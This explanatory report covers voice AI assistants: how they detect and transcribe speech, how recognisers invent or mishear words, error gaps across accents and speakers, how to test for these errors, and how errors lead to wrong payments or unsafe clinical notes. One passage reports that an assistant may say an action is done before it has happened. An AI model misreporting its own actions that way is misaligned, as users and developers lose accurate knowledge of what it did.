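# Voice interfaces for AI assistants: misheard commands, persuasion and trust

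## How a voice assistant listens, decides and speaks

A voice assistant is a program that takes in speech, works out what the speaker said and wants, and answers aloud or carries out a task. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa made such programs familiar in the 2010s, mostly for short commands such as setting a timer. Newer assistants use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, to carry on the conversation. They can hold a long discussion, search the web and operate other software.

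OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, more than 150 million people were talking to ChatGPT each week. That figure includes both dictation and spoken conversation, which OpenAI did not count separately. The number who converse by voice must be smaller, because some people only dictate their questions and read the answers on a screen.

### One request, from microphone to payment

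Suppose a user says "send fifty pounds to Sam" to an assistant with access to a bank account. The microphone produces a stream of numbers, each measuring the sound at one instant. OpenAI's developer guide *Managing GPT-Live sessions* gives a default of 24,000 numbers a second. Nothing in the stream marks where a sentence begins, so a program has to find it, usually through voice activity detection, which separates speech from silence and noise. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* says that in Realtime, the older of the company's two live voice services for developers, this detector by default determines when the user has started and stopped speaking, and therefore when the assistant replies.

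The end of a sentence is harder to detect than the start, because people pause in the middle. A user might say "send fifty pounds to" and then hesitate between Sam and Sarah. The OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a detector that guesses too early cuts the user off, and one that guesses too late makes the assistant feel sluggish. An early guess can also send the wrong amount of money. If a user says "Send fifty pounds to Sam... no, fifteen", the words before the pause are already a complete and valid instruction to send fifty.

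The next step is speech recognition, in which a program called the recogniser converts recorded speech into words. It looks for the words that best fit the sound and one another. "Fifty" and "fifteen" differ by little more than stress and a final consonant, and both go equally well with "pounds", so the surrounding words don't help to tell them apart. Names are hard to recognise for the same reason. A developer can improve accuracy by supplying words for the recogniser to favour, such as the names in the user's contact list; OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists this feature as keyword biasing. Dropping a "please" from the request is harmless, but changing the amount or the name, or losing a "don't", is a critical error, meaning a recognition error that changes what the assistant does.

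A language model now has to turn the words into something a bank's software can use, such as a transfer of £50 to a particular payee. This can go wrong even when the recogniser got every word right, since the user may know two people called Sam. The model issues a tool call, a request that names a function and gives the values to run it with, and ordinary software written by the developer runs the function that moves the money. OpenAI's guide to this arrangement leaves permissions, confirmations and business records to the developer's software. Another OpenAI guide describes an appointment assistant that looks up free slots, asks the user to confirm one and only then books it. A payment could work the same way (find the payee, ask, pay), though it is harder to decide when an assistant needs to ask at all.

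Last, the assistant speaks, and what it says may not match what it has done. The model can generate "I'm sending that now" whether or not the payment has been sent. OpenAI warns developers that a spoken "I'm checking that" doesn't confirm that any work has started, and tells them to have the assistant wait for a result before it reports an action as complete. Sometimes the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the user hears about it. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, a program that tries again may pay Sam twice, so it has to check first whether the original payment succeeded.

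The least obvious risk is that interrupting an assistant can stop its speech without stopping the task. A user who hears "fifty" and shouts "stop" may reasonably assume that the payment has stopped along with the voice. In OpenAI's current system, however, the task can continue after an interruption, and the developer's software has to either finish or cancel it.

### The three designs

ChatGPT's voice feature has gone through three designs since its launch. The comparison between them comes from OpenAI, which is selling the newest, so its judgments about how the older ones feel to use warrant some skepticism. The mechanics are easier to check, since most follow from how each design passes sound and text along.

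The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, a chain of three parts: a speech recogniser, a text model and a synthesiser that turns text into speech. Each part in a cascade waits for the one before it, which makes replies slow. The text model also receives only the words, without their prosody (the pitch, pace, loudness and pauses of speech). A bare transcript can look the same whether a user says "Send fifty pounds to Sam" in a flat voice, as an instruction, or with a rising, incredulous pitch, repeating what a relative has just suggested.

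A cascade makes errors easier to trace, an advantage that OpenAI's account leaves out. The text model works only from the transcript, so an engineer investigating a wrong payment can read the transcript and see whether the recogniser transcribed the amount incorrectly or the model misused a correct one.

Advanced Voice Mode, the successor, used a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without passing through a transcript. Tone and pacing can now influence the answer, and the reply comes sooner because there are fewer handovers. The conversation still proceeds by turns, and a detector decides when the user's turn is over. OpenAI concedes that, because the detector relies on silence, it could mistake a short pause or some background noise for the end of a turn, and the assistant would start talking at the wrong moment.

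Developers who use this design lose a reliable transcript of what the assistant heard. They can run a recogniser alongside the model and store its output, but the model never reads that text. If the stored transcript has "fifteen" and the assistant sent fifty, an engineer cannot tell from the text alone whether the model misheard the user or heard correctly and went wrong later.

This turn-based design remains current. In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling* (2026) quoted the company as saying the model has "GPT-5-class reasoning". OpenAI's documentation still presents cascades, Realtime and the newest design as options for developers.

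The newest design is full-duplex, meaning the assistant can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the telephone. While the assistant is reading back "fifty pounds to Sam", the user can say "fifteen", and the model receives the correction mid-sentence. The model can respond without waiting for a separate detector to determine that the user has finished. But overlapping speech does not form the neat sequence of messages that most software for storing, displaying and checking conversations is designed to handle.

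### Inside GPT-Live

OpenAI added GPT-Live, its full-duplex system, to ChatGPT on 8 July 2026 in two sizes, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. The model processes incoming sound continuously while it produces its own. Many times a second (OpenAI gives no exact rate), it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. So if a user hesitates after "send fifty pounds to", the model doesn't have to act and can keep listening or say a quiet "mhmm".

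A model that has to respond this fast is not the best one for difficult work, so OpenAI uses two. GPT-Live talks with the user and delegates requests that need a web search, longer reasoning or other software to a second model in the background. It can keep the conversation going until the result arrives. At launch the second model was GPT-5.5. Since 10 September developers have been able to build on GPT-Live-1 and pair it with a newer OpenAI model, such as GPT-6 Astra, or with another company's model. The voice model needs help with anything after 31 July 2025, when its own knowledge ends, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*.

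Uberti and Malkani explain how the two models avoid delaying each other. Audio travels between the user and the voice model on one path, and delegated work runs on another, so a slow response from a bank delays news of the payment but doesn't interrupt the speech. To shorten the wait, the system opens a session with the larger model when the call begins and loads the conversation so far, before the user makes a request.

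The same division applies to safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's risks and safety tests, states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, while automated checks run on what the user and the assistant say during the conversation. By the same logic, a developer who connects another company's model gets that model's safety training, whatever its quality.

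The background model typically works on text, so the assistant relies on a transcript when it acts, even though a speech-to-speech design had seemed to make one unnecessary. This is clearest when the developer runs the background model. The signal GPT-Live sends to request help then includes a time and an identifier but none of the user's words. The developer's software has to work out the request from the transcript and its own records, and OpenAI warns that transcripts may contain mistakes. Even if the voice model heard "fifteen" correctly and repeated it to the user, a transcription error could still cause a payment of fifty.

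That transcript arrives in fragments, each with an approximate start and end time. According to OpenAI's guide to managing sessions, no event marks a completed turn, and developers must group the fragments themselves. But the September announcement advertises built-in turn detection. Anyone whose software depends on detecting when the user has finished should test this in their own set-up.

ChatGPT's server also has to infer who currently has the floor, using partial transcripts and timing. It treats the newest message as provisional because the wording and the speaker it is attributed to can both still change. The server makes the message final only once one speaker has held the floor for long enough. Users want to see text at once, so the screen shows the provisional version, but the analytics records include only the final one. A payment program that used the provisional text could act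 on words that the system replaces a moment later.

A voice assistant can also lose details during a long call. GPT-Live can hold 128,000 tokens (the small units into which such models divide text and sound), and audio counts towards the limit. When a conversation has used more than 90% of this space, the system switches to a fresh copy of the voice model, which receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history. That history contains recent messages and, when one is ready, a summary of the older ones. If the user explained in the first minute which Sam she meant, the new copy may not have that detail. OpenAI advises developers to keep their own records of important facts and confirmed actions.

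A newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and developers on 19 November. *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), describes the same division between a voice model and a background model. The new version changes recognition, pronunciation, consistency of voice across languages, and the handling of letters and digits, where mistakes produce wrong amounts and account numbers. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for this version.

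### How speech differs from typed chat

In a typed chat, the user writes a message, sees it, and presses a key to send it. Speech removes these steps, which leads to four differences.

Most of the sound that reaches an open microphone is not meant for the assistant. It comes from traffic, a television, colleagues, or the user talking to somebody else in the room. Speech that the microphone picks up but the speaker does not mean for the assistant is called side talk. For example, "Send fifty pounds to Sam" could be a remark to a husband who is holding his own phone. Typed messages avoid this problem because sending one shows whom it is for. Pricing may make the problem more common. 自由時報 reports that OpenAI has added a standby mode in which the model stops computing after a period of quiet, which the developer sets at 5 to 60 seconds, and resumes when someone speaks. Standby costs $0.02 a minute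 instead of the usual $0.05, so leaving the connection open is now cheaper, but speech from people other than the user can also wake the model.

The assistant can also mishear words that were clear to everyone in the room. A typing slip often leaves a visible misspelling, but a speech recogniser tends to output real words in a plausible order, so its mistakes look like things a person might have said. An assistant needs two separate estimates. Content confidence is the estimated probability that the recogniser got the words right, and addressedness is the probability that the speaker was talking to the assistant rather than making side talk. A newsreader's speech on the television has high content confidence and addressedness close to zero.

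Speech also leaves the user little to reread. With a typed answer, the user can go back to compare two figures, or notice an hour later that an account number was wrong. ChatGPT provides a written conversation view and visual cards for things such as weather and share prices, but a caller on an ordinary telephone has neither. Even the developer may not know exactly what the user heard. When a developer's software passes GPT-Live a result to say aloud, the model may paraphrase it, and the system's acknowledgement confirms only that the text reached the model. For wording that has to be exact, such as a notice that the company is recording the call, OpenAI suggests that developers play a recording they have checked themselves.

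Finally, a voice carries social signals that text mostly lacks. Within a few words, listeners form an impression of a speaker's age, sex, origin, mood and confidence, and they do the same with a machine. Developers choose these signals. OpenAI's catalogue of additional voices labels each one feminine or masculine and most by region, from Irish to Southern US, and a written instruction can set the tone and pace. The "mhmm" is also a social signal. A person's "mhmm" is some evidence of attention and understanding, but GPT-Live has learned to make the sound at suitable moments, and it gives the user very little evidence of whether the model heard "fifteen" or "fifty".

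Such signals may change users' trust in an assistant, their reliance on it, or both. Trust is a user's belief that the assistant will get things right and act in the user's interest. Reliance means acting on what the assistant says. A user can rely on an assistant she distrusts, for example when she needs to send money while driving and has no other way to do it.

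## Measuring what the assistant mishears

### Word error rate and critical errors

Developers usually rate a recogniser by its word error rate. They run it on recordings that a person has already transcribed, line up the two transcripts so that as few words as possible disagree, and compute

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100%, because nothing limits how many words a recogniser can add.

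Suppose a nurse tells an assistant, "Give fifteen milligrams of morphine at nine tonight." If the recogniser outputs "fifty" for "fifteen", it has made one substitution in eight words, a word error rate of 12.5%, and the patient could receive more than three times the intended dose. If it instead drops "of" and "at", the two deletions double the error rate to 25%, although nobody reading the transcript would misunderstand it.

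Word error rate is misleading because it gives every error the same weight. A developer wants to know the expected harm, which is the frequency of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it causes, summed over all kinds. Word error rate is the same sum with every harm set to 1. This is a tolerable approximation for television captions, but not for an assistant that handles medicine or money. An update that fixes ten dropped "of"s but introduces one wrong dose improves the score while making the assistant more dangerous.

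It is hard to agree on exactly how serious each error is, so the practical remedy is to count critical errors separately. Before the test, someone marks the words in each reference transcript that would change what the assistant does if misheard: numbers with their units, names, negations and, in medicine, drug names. The critical error rate is the share of requests in which the recogniser got at least one of these words wrong. Requests are a sensible unit because one wrong number spoils a request however many other words are right. The scoring program has to treat "15 mg" and "fifteen milligrams" as equal. It also has to search the recogniser's output for numbers and negations that nobody spoke, because an added "not" matches no marked word in the transcript.

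This count also works for a speech-to-speech model, which produces no transcript to score. The tester compares the dose or payee in the tool call with what the speaker said, but the count then includes errors in understanding as well as in hearing.

Even with a low word error rate, many requests can contain a mistake. If a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong and the errors fall independently, 34% of eight-word requests (1 − 0.95⁸) contain at least one error. Real errors cluster in difficult recordings, so the true share is usually lower. Speech full of numbers and names can be much harder to recognise than ordinary sentences. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) put sound-alike errors at 50 to 61% for three models on air-traffic control recordings, against 9 to 18% on audiobook readings.

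### How recognisers come to invent words

Speech recognisers confuse words that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", and they also invent words. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) distinguishes invented words from sound-alike errors as fluent output with no connection to the recording. Word error rate counts both kinds of error together. It is undefined when nobody has spoken, because it is calculated by dividing by the number of words spoken (N), which is then zero.

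Most of the research concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and many developers still run. Its encoder converts the sound into an internal representation, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, choosing whatever best fits both the sound and the text so far. As Zolkepli explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), this decoder is a language model. When the sound gives it little information, it relies mostly on patterns learned from text and writes a plausible sentence. To leave the transcript empty, it would have to choose the end-of-transcript token first. It sees few examples of this in training, because the people who assemble speech collections usually keep only the parts where someone is talking.

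*The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper often has the information it needs to stay silent when there is no speech. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state separated speech from non-speech perfectly on the paper's 1,060 clips. Clips from the same source could appear in both training and test, so the classifier may do worse on other audio. Whisper also gave the end token a higher score when there was no speech, but often gave the first word of an invented sentence an even higher one.

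*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, made the problem widely known. They ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023. Of these, 5,335 came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 7,805 came from a control group. The researchers looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the first run and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in the second.

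The team confirmed by hand that 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained invented text. They judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence, made up a person's relatives or illnesses, or directed readers to a website. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the gap, since 41% of the aphasia recordings' duration had no voice, compared with 15% for the controls. The 1.4% figure is likely an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that came out the same both times.

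By December 2023, Whisper failed on only 12 of the 187 segments. The team found no comparable inventions when it ran the same segments through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favoured the other recognisers because the team had chosen the segments for Whisper's failures, so a recogniser that invents text on different audio would show no problem on them.

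Later tests have found the same problem in recognisers from other developers. Borodin and colleagues ran 15 recognisers on 630 clips of silence, noise and instrumental music, for which the correct transcript is always empty. The table shows results for six of the recognisers, along with their word error rates on clearly read audiobooks.

| Recogniser | How it produces text | Word error rate | Non-speech clips with words |
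|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | Decoder writes token by token | 1.4% | 77.5% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Decoder writes token by token | 2.0% | 77.0% |
| Whisper-small | Decoder writes token by token | 3.4% | 96.2% |
| HuBERT-large | Labels each slice of sound | 2.0% | 61.4% |
| Conformer-CTC | Labels each slice of sound | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| Conformer-RNN-T | Labels slices, using the text so far | 1.7% | 1.9% |

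Canary-1B, from the chipmaker Nvidia, has the lowest word error rate in the table but still writes words for three-quarters of the clips. The recognisers that process the sound slice by slice can mark any slice as blank, so an empty transcript is a normal output for them. This helps most of them a good deal, but not HuBERT-large.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. For Whisper-large-v3 alone, Barański and colleagues got 40.3% in 2025, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model. Zolkepli found words in 61.9% of transcripts of room tone and 97.0% of transcripts of music. Counting a stray full stop as output raised both to 100%. To find out how often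 an assistant will invent requests in a kitchen, a developer has to test it on kitchen noise.

Newer recognisers often use a full large language model as the decoder. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found invented text for 25.2% of noise recordings with Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and 29.3% with FunASR, another recent recogniser. *From Transcription to Reformulation* (2026) measured a rate of 9.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-ASR on a different set of 520 segments. These rates are lower than Whisper's, which were measured on other recordings, but they are not low for a microphone that stays open all day.

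Speech recognisers built on large language models also fail in ways of their own. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes recognisers that translate speech or obey spoken commands instead of transcribing them. General audio models can invent speech too. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash was given a recording with no intelligible speech and reported a woman asking whether someone had seen a film. An OpenAI model also failed on that recording. Both models are now old, and one example doesn't show how often such errors happen.

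The invented text is often a stock phrase, such as "thank you for watching". Filtering out such phrases would also delete real speech, since users say "thank you" and "okay". Whisper can also transcribe noise as repeated acknowledgements. If an assistant has just asked whether to send fifty pounds to Sam, it could take an invented "okay" as consent.

Training a recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It produced words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for Whisper-large-v3, but recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. Borodin and colleagues retrained the end token of Whisper-small and cut invented output from 91.7% of clips to 3.3%, but the retrained model returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech,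 42.7% of noisy speech and 38.7% of accented speech.

Borodin and colleagues suggest scoring both failures together, as

cost = invented words per minute + κ × deleted words per minute

where κ says how much worse a deleted word is than an invented one, allowing for how much speech and non-speech the assistant receives. Unmodified Whisper-small invented 32.5 words a minute and deleted 1.6. Raising the end token's score by a fixed amount changed these to 10.1 and 17.6. Setting the two costs equal gives κ = 22.4/16, or 1.4. If a lost word matters more than 1.4 times as much as an invented one, the developer should leave the model alone.

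Zolkepli got better results by adding recordings in which someone does say the stock phrases to Whisper's training data. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real voice-free recordings. A simpler measure is to put a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser. In Borodin and colleagues' tests, Whisper-small wrote words for 1.3% of non-speech clips when used with one such detector. However, they allowed the detector to reject up to 10% of real speech and set its threshold on the same clips they tested it on.

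### Which speakers it mishears most

An average error rate is of little use to a user if the recogniser works much worse for people who talk like her. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial recognisers and found roughly twice the error rate for Black speakers as for white speakers. Those systems are long out of date, but Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* with nine newer recognisers and about 43,000 recorded utterances. To compare ethnic groups, they used recordings of American speakers reading from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results.

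Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.8% of white speakers' words, a threefold gap. Whisper-large-v3 had a much smaller gap, 10.2% against 9.4%, but only because it did badly with both groups. Testers need to publish the error rate for each group, because the ratio alone would make Whisper look like the better choice for Black users, who would get more errors from it.

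Accent produced even larger differences. Whisper-large-v3 made errors on 19.0% of words from speakers with Indian accents and 3.6% of words from Canadians. About half of the errors on Indian accents were added words, many of them from the decoder repeating a phrase in a loop. In one recording, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a much smaller gap, with error rates of 7.8% and 4.6%. But a recogniser that is about equally accurate across accents in a quiet room may not be in a noisy one. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels (speech ten times as powerful as the noise), Qwen's error rate for Indian accents rose to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly to 3.9%.

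The evidence on age is inconsistent. In the collection with shared sentences, Whisper-large-v3 had its highest error rate, 11.4%, on speakers aged 46 to 65, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had its lowest, 2.8%, on the same group. In a second collection, both models had their highest error rates on speakers in their twenties. Neither collection is much help in estimating error rates for people over 65, because the age groups stop at 65 in the first and at the fifties in the second.

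For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 homes for four weeks, with users aged 66 to 94. Each speaker had a recorder that started when Alexa's light came on and ran for ten seconds after it went off, to catch remarks and failed attempts that Amazon's logs leave out. Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 went wrong, almost one in four.

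Speech recognition caused 154 of these failures, but only 40 were wrong transcriptions. When one man asked about Joe Biden's family, Alexa transcribed "virus family" and told him about the Mayaro virus. In most of the other speech recognition failures, Alexa missed the request or captured only part of it, and a test on neatly cut recordings would find few of these. Another 406 failures came after Alexa captured the words correctly, most often because it misinterpreted the request. Users' next attempts fixed only about a quarter of the errors, and the error rate did not stabilize as people gained experience.

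The study had no younger group, so it couldn't measure how much age contributed. It also used the older Alexa. The researchers added a version connected to ChatGPT halfway through, but few participants tried it. Some failures happened because the assistant cut people off while they were still working out what to ask. GPT-Live can keep listening through a pause, which might help with those.

Speech impairments can widen the gap further. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested people with dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles blur the speech. Commercial recognisers did reasonably well on mild cases but much worse on moderate ones. General audio models with their default settings did no better on the moderate cases. The test left out utterances of one or two words, so it didn't measure how reliably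 these systems recognise a command like "stop" from such a speaker.

Outside a laboratory, error rates can be too high for a usable transcript, as they were for both Black and white patients in one set of clinical recordings. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between patients and nurses in home healthcare. With Amazon's general-purpose recogniser, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

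### When confidence misleads

An assistant could avoid many critical errors if it could identify the words it had probably misheard. Content confidence is meant to help by estimating how likely each word is to be right. A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the words it gives 80% confidence are right. Testers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the words into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of words. If a recogniser gives the 200 words in a band an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 160 right, its accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1.

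Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured how noise affects calibration. They mixed each of 400 sentences with noise at 29 levels, from +10 down to −18 decibels, and ran the results through a medium-sized Whisper model. At 0 decibels speech and noise are equally powerful, and at −10 the noise is ten times as powerful.

Accuracy began to fall quickly below 0 decibels, but calibration stayed good until somewhere between −5 and −10. In moderate noise, Whisper makes more mistakes and its confidence drops roughly in step, which gives the assistant a reason to ask again. In heavier noise, confidence becomes a less reliable warning. Huo and colleagues found that wrong tokens with a confidence of at least 0.7 made up 5.0% of all tokens at 5 to 10 decibels and 11.1% at −18 to −5. The true figures are probably higher, because the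 researchers first removed transcripts that were obviously invented. A likely reason for these confident errors, as for invented words, is that noise hides the sound without weakening the decoder's predictions of what usually comes next.

Huo and colleagues trained a small program to spot overconfident tokens and lower their confidence scores. In the heaviest noise, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036, and overconfident mistakes from 11.1% of tokens to 6.6%. But it barely improved the recogniser's ability to tell right words from wrong ones. When the threshold was set so that the assistant accepted the same share of wrong words as it rejected of right ones, that share was 28.8% before the correction and 27.8% after. The corrected scores match the recogniser's actual accuracy more closely, but the assistant still can't reliably use them to pick out mistakes.

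Confidence scores are good enough for payments only if they are reliable for amounts and names. An average over the whole sentence can hide a low score for "fifteen" among high scores for "send", "pounds" and "to". The developer should check calibration on amounts and names alone, separately for each noise level and group of speakers.

### A test procedure

The speakers should resemble the people who will use the assistant, with a similar range of accents and dialects, and should include people over 65 and people with speech impairments. They should all read the same critical requests, so that differences in results between groups come from the voices. The test should include both versions of requests that are easily confused, such as those with "fifteen" and "fifty" or "do" and "don't". If it included only "fifty", a recogniser that always guesses "fifty" could score perfectly. Speakers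 should also make some requests in their own words, because people hesitate and correct themselves more when they aren't reading aloud.

The tester records everyone in a quiet room and then makes noisy copies by computer. Ginjala and colleagues added noise at 20, 10 and 0 decibels, echoes lasting 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, and silences. For an assistant that has to work in loud places, −5 and −10 decibels are also worth adding, given what Huo and colleagues found. People raise their voices in loud rooms, and adding noise by computer can't reproduce that, so the test also needs some recordings from real loud rooms.

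Each noisy copy has a clean original, so any difference between them comes from the noise. The tester compares only the pairs in which the recogniser got one version right and the other wrong, because the rest give no evidence of the noise's effect. Suppose that, out of 300 pairs, the recogniser gets only the clean version right in 12 and only the noisy version right in 2. If noise made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

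A separate set of recordings should contain no speech, and the tester counts any transcribed words as errors. These recordings should be uncut and come from the rooms where people will use the assistant. Zolkepli searched existing collections for failures by Whisper and found them in 54.7% of clips from unedited online video, 0.41% of clips from podcasts and videos cut to the speech, and 0.05% of clips of parliamentary speeches.

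The rarer the error a developer needs to rule out, the more test requests are needed. If the true critical error rate is p, the chance of seeing no critical errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a recogniser that handles 300 requests without a critical error could still have an error rate of about 1%. At a bank handling 10,000 spoken payments a day, that would mean about 100 wrong payments a day. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate after n requests with no critical errors is 3/n, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free requests.

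That limit applies to each group and noise level separately, so 300 error-free trials spread over six accents provide little evidence about any one accent. Similarly, 300 requests from ten people are not 300 independent trials, since a recogniser that mishears one man's "fifteen" will probably mishear it every time. It is better to have many speakers with a few requests each. A single error in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes that error, the next test needs new recordings, because a recogniser adjusted to pass the old ones will perform better on them than on new ones.

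## Tracing recognition errors to harm in clinics, vehicles and robots

A misheard word causes harm only if the rest of the system fails to catch it. When a recogniser transcribes a nurse's "fifteen milligrams of morphine" as "fifty", the language model that processes the transcript might flag the high dose for confirmation. It might also copy "fifty" into the drug chart, or include it in a tidy note that looks more trustworthy than the raw transcript. A developer needs to measure how often each outcome occurs.

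### From a wrong word to a wrong action

A paired comparison, like the one between clean and noisy recordings, can show whether a recognition error caused the harm. The developer runs each request twice, once with a correct transcript and once with the recogniser's, and keeps everything else the same. The developer then compares both results with what the speaker asked for. Comparing the results only with each other isn't enough, because a model can misunderstand a correct transcript.

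If the correct transcript leads to the right action and the misheard one leads to a wrong action, the recognition error caused the wrong action. If both lead to a wrong action, a better recogniser alone wouldn't have helped. Occasionally only the misheard transcript leads to the right action, and the developer has to subtract these cases from the first group or the test will overstate the harm from recognition errors.

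*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) applies this method to automatic speech recognition (ASR) of 594 requests in synthetic speech. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose the right action for 82.3% of the requests when given correct transcripts and 74.9% when given transcripts from Whisper-large-v3. Recognition errors therefore lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, and the model's own mistakes lowered it by more than twice as much. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes of its own, but its input would contain the same recognition errors.

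The researchers also edited 210 of the requests, one change at a time, to see which words matter most. The middle column of the table gives the resulting fall in correct actions. The last column shows how often a wrong action followed when real recognisers made each kind of error. A transcript with several errors counts in several rows of the last column, so those figures don't isolate the effect of any one word.

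| Word affected | Fall in correct actions after one edit | Recogniser errors followed by a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 points | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| Number | 21.9 points | 35 of 104 (34%) |
| Name | 17.1 points | 37 of 128 (29%) |
| Word that selects the action | 12.4 points | 23 of 87 (26%) |
| Other value the action needs | 9.5 points | 29 of 159 (18%) |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 points | 19 of 201 (9%) |
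| Anything else | 1.4 points | 17 of 236 (7%) |

The words rank in the same order in both columns, which supports counting critical errors separately from the word error rate. The percentages in the middle column are harder to believe. A model that receives "32" cannot recover the "22" that the user said, so a changed number should spoil nearly every request that the model would otherwise get right. In this test it spoiled about a quarter of the requests. Wang and colleagues do not explain why, so the ranking is safer to use than the percentages.

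In nearly half of the 216 cases where an edit turned a right action into a wrong one, the model called the right function with a wrong value. A program that checks only whether the call is well formed would accept all of these calls.

A language model can correct a speech recogniser's error when the rest of the sentence or the situation makes the intended word clear, but it can also damage a good transcript. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives examples of both. Whisper transcribed a question about airline meals almost perfectly as "what is meal code sb", and an ordinary correction step, in which a language model rewrites the recogniser's output, changed "meal" to "me 1". In other cases the step deleted words that the speaker had said. A developer who adds such a step should count how many transcripts it damages as well as how many it repairs.

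Assistants that look things up can also compound a recognition error. Some search in several steps, using the results of one search to word the next, so a wrong name at the start can send every later search after the wrong person. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) attributes most of the failures in such a system to names that the recogniser had corrupted. One of the remedies it tests replaces each name with the closest-sounding one in the system's index. This suits a misspelt version of a known name, but if the user mentions somebody who isn't in the index, it could substitute a different person's name.

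### Notes written from consultations

Many clinics now use an ambient scribe, software that writes consultation notes. It records the doctor and patient talking, a recogniser transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note of symptoms, medicines, allergies and plans. The doctor is supposed to check the note before signing it. Because nobody has given a command, a recognition error has no immediate visible effect. An error the doctor misses goes into the record, where the next doctor will read it.

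In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how noise affects AI-written consultation notes. They added noise at three levels to each of 272 recordings of simulated consultations in English, about 52 hours in all. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote notes from the transcripts with the same instructions every time.

GPT-5.2 listed the medical facts in human transcripts of the consultations, and physicians corrected the lists. GPT-5.2 then scored each note against the corrected lists from 1 to 5. A note counted as unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, which meant it had at least one major error that could plausibly put the patient at risk, such as a wrong number or a missing warning sign.

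| Signal-to-noise ratio | Unsafe notes with office, cafeteria or traffic noise | Unsafe notes with background speech |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 15 decibels | 27.2% | 66.9% |
| 10 decibels | 25.7% | 78.7% |
| 5 decibels | 40.4% | 91.5% |

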